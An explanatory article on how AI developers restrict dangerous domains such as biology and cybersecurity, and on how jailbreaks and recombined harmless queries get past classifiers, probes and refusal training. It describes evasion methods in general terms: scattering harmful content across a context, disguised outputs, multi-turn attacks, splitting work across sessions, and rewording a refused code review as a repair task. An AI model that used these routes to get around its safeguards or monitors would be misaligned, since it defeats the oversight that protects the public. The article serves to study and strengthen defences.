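# Jailbreaks and Recombined Harmless Queries as Routes Around Domain-Based AI Safeguards

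## What domain safeguards restrict and where they act

A domain safeguard restricts what an AI model will do in one subject area, such as virology or offensive cybersecurity, and leaves other subjects open. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use domain safeguards because a model that can explain cell biology to a schoolchild may also be able to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. Users have two main ways around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give an answer its safeguards should have stopped. In recombination, the user collects answers that the safeguards permit and combines them into knowledge that the developer meant to restrict. How well either route works depends on which subjects the developer restricts and where in the system the restriction acts.

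### Why developers restrict by subject

Domain safeguards restrict few subjects. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the AI developers that belong to the Forum mainly guard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The paper also raises a concern about models acting on their own, which has little to do with subject matter.

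The five tests in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* largely explain why safeguards cover these subjects and not, for example, law or finance. OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Bad legal advice does real harm, but to one client at a time, and another lawyer can often repair it, whereas nobody can recall a released virus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, includes in its definition of severity a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

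Developers do not treat all CBRN subjects alike. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and puts biology first because its worst outcomes are more severe. A working nuclear weapon requires a great deal of classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that no chatbot can supply.

Severity alone does not justify a restriction, because blocking a model protects nobody if a library gives the same help. Developers therefore consider uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model beyond what they could do without it, but they measure it against different baselines. OpenAI's middle tier for CBRN risk covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Its top tier covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,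 or that can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no human involved. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets a stricter baseline in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), where significant uplift means capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. A model that only matches a free competitor may therefore offer substantial uplift over the tools of 2021 but none over what is available now.

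Uplift in biology is hard to measure directly. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand points out that nobody can run the decisive test, which would be to watch someone build a bioweapon. In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says there is no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology. The available evidence is mostly developers' own judgement. For example, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on accounts it investigated, describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so all of the exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. Although this is a developer's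 estimate about its own product, it shows that a safeguard can reduce uplift without ending the conversation.

Safeguards restrict more as models improve. Anthropic's safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to keep novices from recreating known bioweapons, according to company statements quoted by the radio station WDBO; those on its newer models also restrict a wide range of dual-use research queries. The same has happened in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company rates as Critical for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

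### Knowledge with two uses

Much of the knowledge in the restricted subjects is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why its classifiers block so much ordinary science. Doctors also treat migraine with tiny injections of botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon. In cybersecurity, patching a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

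A developer can try to draw the line at a later step. In one such attempt, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model may look for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them. Biology has fewer clearly separate steps of this kind, and experts disagree about where the line falls even when they have a full description of the work. In its misuse report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that it found concerning, while stating that it was not asserting any intent to harm. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, the virologist Kristian Andersen objected in the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. An automated filter with only a few sentences to go on will not settle such disagreements.

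### One question at each layer

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives this question as an example: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A student might see it in an immunology exam. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus that antibodies will miss. Wybitul argues that the harm in such requests depends on who is asking and why, which the text of the request doesn't reveal. A developer can act on such a request at five points.

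The earliest safeguards act on the training data, where developers can use keyword filters or automated classifiers to remove documents before the model learns from them. If the filter removes only material on weapons, the model still gives a good answer to a student's virology question, whoever asks it. If the filter removes all of virology, the student gets a poor answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model can also acquire a worrying capability by connecting harmless documents, a problem that no choice of filter avoids. Users can also restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

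A developer can also change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. One experimental approach confines a domain's knowledge to a module, a set of weights that the developer can delete or switch off. If a virology module is switched off, a student who asks a virology question gets only what the model can work out from general biology, instead of a full answer. An older approach, unlearning, tries to remove the knowledge from a model after training.

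Refusal training comes next. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, and reward it for responses that people or other AI systems prefer. The model then answers or refuses based on the text it receives. Nothing in the student's question looks harmful, so the model will probably answer it, even if an attacker types the same words. The attacker could also copy any context the student adds, such as having an exam on Friday. Wybitul stresses that such context is of little use because the user supplies all of it.

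Classifiers sit around the main model. A classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that scores requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for its Fable 5 and 5.1 models, lists the subjects that trigger a block, including offensive cybersecurity and a large fraction of dual-use biology, such as virology. In the company's own apps, the system normally passes a blocked biology request to a less capable model, Opus 5, and tells the user about the switch. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology, so the student would very likely have got an answer from Opus 5. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let through far more educational and health questions.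 The student's question is both educational and about virology, so whether it is blocked now depends on how the classifier weighs the two.

The last place safeguards act is the account, where the service checks who the user is before it releases certain material. Wybitul sketches a scheme for pathogen biology in which basic knowledge stays open, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins fall in the top category, which requires a biosafety certificate. An attacker without credentials can't get the restricted material, but neither can the student, who is very unlikely to hold a biosafety certificate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run some form of vetted access for advanced capabilities.

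None of these layers handles the question well alone, and developers do not claim that any does. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns, each imperfect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise presents several protections, from alignment training to monitoring, as defence in depth.

### Stateless and stateful safeguards

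Safeguards also differ in whether they use information from earlier activity. A stateless safeguard evaluates each request or conversation alone, though it may cover more than the message the user typed. The checks on Fable, for example, also cover files and web search results. A stateful safeguard also uses earlier activity, across conversations or across users. The Frontier Model Forum includes past user interactions among the inputs that detection systems can analyse.

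A stateful classifier could distinguish the student's sentence about antibodies in the middle of a term's revision from the same sentence after two months of questions about a single pathogen, whereas a stateless classifier has only the sentence itself. People who misuse models appear to know about this limitation. In the conventional weapons cases that Anthropic investigated, which included guided rockets and a drone swarm, the actors split their work across many sessions to conceal its overall purpose.

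Safeguards that track activity across requests require the provider to store those requests. Anthropic keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to detect misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. With Fable 5.1, however, Anthropic lets eligible business customers go without any retention until a system that stores the data under the customer's own control is ready. A provider that keeps nothing cannot compare today's request with last week's, and at least one platform in Anthropic's misuse report used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

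### What a small error rate costs

A false refusal is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. Wybitul puts the rate for Constitutional Classifiers at around 0.5%, which sounds negligible. Take a service that receives ten million legitimate requests a day:

10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 wrong blocks a day.

Suppose, for illustration, that the same day's traffic also includes 100 malicious requests and the classifier catches them all. It has then blocked 50,100 requests, 99.8% of them from people doing nothing wrong. A single block is therefore very weak evidence against a user, and a service that banned accounts after one block would mostly ban innocent people. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the mistaken blocks are distributed. Virologists and nurses will trigger a biology classifier far more often than people who ask for help with a poem.

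Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that slightly disguised harmful requests are blocked too. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and has been narrowing it since. The August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, and Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. Part of the cybersecurity improvement came from a policy change that allows the model to look for vulnerabilities, so a request to find one no longer counts as something to block. The lower false-positive rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become better at telling defenders from attackers.

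There may be a limit to how much classifiers can improve. Two of Anthropic's five biology cases involved venoms and toxins, in projects with largely therapeutic aims. The work went ahead mostly unimpeded because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that where nobody can reliably infer intent from technical requests, a classifier cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm.

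### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's weights, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges, so a determined attacker who gets past them can still reach all of it. An access rule placed in front of the same model has the same weakness. Data filtering and removable modules try to keep the knowledge out of the model so that a jailbreak cannot release it.

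In Anthropic's experiments, unlearning behaved more like a refusal than like filtering, because a small amount of fine-tuning brought the suppressed knowledge back. When the module containing that knowledge was deleted instead, the model was about as hard to retrain as one that had never been trained on the data.

Keeping knowledge out of a model has its own difficulty, which Anthropic calls a deeper open problem. Some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The student's question is a plausible example. A model that knew nothing about how antibodies recognise viruses would be safer in one narrow respect, but it couldn't teach immunology. A developer who wants the model to teach immunology has to leave that knowledge in, where it is also available to anyone who can use it as one part of something harmful.

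## Jailbreaks and the classifiers built to stop them

A developer that leaves dual-use knowledge in a model depends on its safeguards to withstand jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are of little use to a serious attacker because they work on one question and fail on the next, and making a weapon involves many questions. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most forbidden questions in a domain. Testers disagree about how many "most" is. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a majority of the target questions, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In an early contest described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a winner needed detailed answers to all ten questions. A developer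 that uses a stricter definition can more easily say truthfully that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

### Why refusal training is not enough

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) described FAR.AI's attacks on the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights are public. The model refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly, on subjects including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak, none of which required complicated code or expertise in machine learning. In every domain, between 98% and 100% of attempts succeeded.

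These attacks took between fifteen minutes and about two and a half hours to develop. The quickest took so little time because somebody had already posted it on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can't do much about this now, because it can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

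Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to word a request so that it no longer resembles the training examples. The model may then answer as it would have without that training.

Closed models have the same weakness. Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a 2024 version of Claude that had its refusal training but no classifiers, and 86% of them succeeded. The set included many of the most effective attacks Anthropic knew, so a typical attempt would succeed less often, though attackers can also choose effective attacks.

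### From a written list to a filter

Anthropic responded by placing Constitutional Classifiers around the model. They are named after the constitution their training starts from, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Such a list is far too short to train a classifier on, so the developers, with Claude's help, turn its entries into many invented prompts and answers, some harmless and some harmful. They then translate these examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. A classifier trained only on plainly worded requests would probably be as easy to fool as a model protected only by refusal training.

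The developers train two classifiers on this material. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. The developers also train both classifiers on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to limit false refusals.

This design lets the developer change the rules without starting again. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Rewriting the constitution took several weeks, which is a long wait for a virologist who needs access, though still faster than training a new model.

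### What the first version achieved

Anthropic tested a prototype classifier system in a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders to find flaws. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got it to answer all ten, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

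Anthropic then built a lighter version of the classifiers. It cut the jailbreak success rate on the 10,000 machine-written prompts from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from live traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. The safeguards held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker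 would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have fixed them. However, a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter harmful content among harmless material within a single context and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer would not flag it.

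These attacks reduce the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, but its score fell to 32.3% under one such attack, not far above guessing, and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get much less reliable science than DeepSeek's jailbroken model would provide. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests to them that attackers could find other methods that damage the model less.

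### Reading the answer beside the prompt

Both weaknesses arose because the work was split between two classifiers, and the output classifier never read the prompt. Anthropic's redesign, published in January 2026, uses a single exchange classifier for both jobs. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new stretch of the answer, as the model writes it, together with everything before it. An answer in code that may look harmless by itself is much more suspicious when read with the prompt that set up the code.

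The exchange classifier cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by more than half, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model had to process every answer. Cunningham and colleagues offset the extra cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier checks only whether the content relates to biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. The student's question about antibodies would go to OpenAI's second tier because of its topic alone.

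The last change made the first tier almost free. As a language model processes text, it computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word), and normally discards them after use. A linear probe reuses them in a very simple formula:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations at the current token, W is a set of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

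The probe is harder to train than to run because it has to score an answer that is still incomplete, while the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph of chemistry and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score before σ converts it and τ is a constant. Tokens that the probe confidently scores as harmless then have almost no effect on training, while confident false alarms have a large one. Cunningham and colleagues also average z over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

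On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system), the probe did almost as well as the larger of two separate classifiers. It also made different mistakes from the classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything and a separate classifier reads what the probe escalates. The decision uses a weighted average of their scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. However, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

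During a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would block 5,000, some of them justifiably. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They used language models to grade a jailbreak's answers to eight forbidden questions, and counted the jailbreak as high-risk if more than five answers each scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

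| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Extra computing cost (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

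Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement, but the redesign does not account for all of it. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one does. The robustness figures rest on very few discovered vulnerabilities, so chance could easily explain the difference between the last two rows. The reduction in compute is much clearer. The probe at least cut the cascade's compute to an eighth with no visible loss of protection.

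Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system and found one high-risk failure, which took the person who found it 30 hours. No jailbreak got answers to all eight questions.

### How rival systems compare

Until 2026, developers mostly compared their safeguards with their own earlier versions. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI attacked four models under the same conditions. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, automatically recombined these into many attacks, and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding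 one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. With some models, an expert who learned from each success found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warns that finding no jailbreaks doesn't certify a model as secure. The comparison between models still matters, because people can try another model when one refuses. Fable 5's classifiers therefore reduce uplift only where Fable 5 can do something that Grok can't.

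The networking company Cisco found higher failure rates even among well-defended models, partly because its tests differed. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested each model with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Across 15 closed models, Cisco reports attack success rates of 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026), the rate rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% for conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. The highest rate, 88.3%, was for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

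Cisco's figure is the share of attacks that succeed, so a successful attack counts toward it even if the same approach would fail on every other question. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek also counted successes this way, but FAR.AI's leaderboard counts only attacks that work across most of a domain. A model could therefore be jailbroken in one in ten conversations on Cisco's test and still have no known universal jailbreak.

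Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed 34.1% of the single-prompt attacks but only 7.9% of the conversations. This is odd because an attacker with several turns can always begin with the best single prompt, and so should do at least as well. The conversations probably used different attacks that worked less well on this model. Cisco's rates measure only how well its own attacks worked, and a better attacker might succeed considerably more often.

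In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story for The Next Web under a headline that gives success rates of up to 88%, but that number appears to be Grok's from the May study, not a rate for bioweapon questions. The finding also doesn't measure uplift, because "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from an encyclopaedia entry to a laboratory protocol. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a safeguard can evidently block public health officials while still letting a patient attacker through.

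### Safeguards on the newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which verified organisations can use with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone who got past Fable's classifiers would therefore gain access to abilities that others have to apply for.

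Those abilities are growing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was still some way from supplying a workable plan.

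Fable 5.2 still refuses most biology research. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm that they are, and neither could Fable 5.1's lower false-positive rate, so support for the claim depends on how hard people have attacked the new version.

According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A pre-release test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio shows how classifiers can mask such a problem. SecureBio received several versions of the model, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026)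 states that an early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

With the full safeguards on, the model had refused these requests throughout. A tester with access only to the finished product would have found nothing wrong, although one of its layers had almost stopped working on this task. Defence in depth worked as intended here, since the classifiers compensated for the model's weakness. But a perfect score for the whole system can hide its dependence on a single layer, and an attacker who beats that layer will meet no further resistance.

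Google's design for Gemini 4 Argon resembles Anthropic's. The article *Gemini 4 Argon*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, describes three real-time protections. Google analyses each request in the context of the conversation, uses detectors inside the model to catch inputs that only look harmless, and monitors the model's reasoning so it can end a conversation that becomes a problem. In Google's own tests, the model blocks more CBRN prompts than its predecessors did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers monitoring after launch, action against accounts and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

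The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, compares these newer models by the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Rates this low can still add up. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon:

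1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51
1 − (1 − 0.057)^12 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and improves the odds, while a provider that notices dozens of blocked requests may close the account. One success also falls far short of a universal jailbreak. Still, a per-attempt rate means little unless one knows how many attempts the provider will tolerate.

### When nobody has found a universal jailbreak

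Developers often report that testers looked for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. How much should this reassure anyone? Anthropic's redesigned system went through about 198,000 attempts without a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Against the older design, testers found four such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. If the redesign had made no difference at all, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 198,000 × 4 / 695,000 ≈ 1.14 of them on average. The chance of finding none would then have been

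e^(−1.14) ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. This treats the attempts as independent and equally skilled, and in fact Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between the two rounds. Even so, a zero from a test of this size is compatible with no improvement. The case for the redesign has to rest on other evidence too, such as its performance on recorded attacks and the plain sense of reading an answer beside its prompt.

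A longer search can also miss jailbreaks that a better one finds. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage cascade, nearly three times as many as on the final system, and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty hunters' failure to find one therefore reflected who took part and the methods they used, and there is no obvious reason to interpret the same result for the final system differently.

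The absence of public reports is even weaker evidence. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they discover. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which earns its income from such discoveries, but the argument doesn't depend on that financial interest. If reporting a jailbreak is risky, some people who find one won't report it, and anyone who intends to use it won't either.

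During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifier could act as jailbreaks without any clever prompting, because a classifier can't block text it never receives. A good test result for one version therefore may not hold for the next. The tests also leave out users who combine permitted answers outside the service without ever asking a forbidden question.

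A serious search does give a rough minimum for the time and money a jailbreak takes. FAR.AI's fifteen minutes against DeepSeek and the 30 hours behind the one high-risk failure in Anthropic's final system measure different things, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. Needing that much effort will stop many people who act on impulse or lack skill, but it offers much less protection against a government. According to the US intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites in its account of Fable 5's safeguards, several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and such a programme could easily supply $14,000 or a few weeks of expert time.

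The term "universal" also sets an awkward threshold. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as high-risk only if it produces detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, so one that produces only five doesn't qualify. Whether those five answers matter depends on which five they are and what the person asking already knew. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks by severity.

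## How the severity of a new jailbreak is judged

Jailbreaks vary widely in severity, so knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is of little use by itself. One jailbreak might get the model to point out a bug that any security scanner would find, while another might give anyone who copies a sentence from a forum access to everything the developer restricts. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a newly reported jailbreak was, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

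### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called.

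An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

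The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

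Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, describes a narrow, potential jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. It doesn't mention the exploit code. By June 30, Anthropic had compared Fable's results with those of other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

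*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) recounts the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

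Sacks judged the jailbreak by the power of the model behind the guardrails, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers got out of the model. Sacks's argument would succeed if the same technique had also unlocked capabilities that only Mythos has, but no public evidence shows that it did. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, who had spoken with technical staff involved, also said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the controls, but their signatures add little evidence on the technical question, since Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her hadn't read Amazon's report.

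The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still called the severity contested. It also points out that, according to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. That sounds at least as serious as Amazon's finding, but it didn't lead to a recall.

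The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

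The fix seems to have taken little, if anything, away from attackers, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this hurts the organisations that most need help, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

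### What the cyber safeguards allow, monitor and block

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't stop. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, summarises the possible responses as allow, monitor or block. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
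| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
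| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; fixing simple or known flaws; analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Monitoring presumably matters most for the low-risk requests that get through. The prohibited group includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as ways of evading detection. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk group, the same action can be a crime or a paid security test, depending on who does it and with whose permission.

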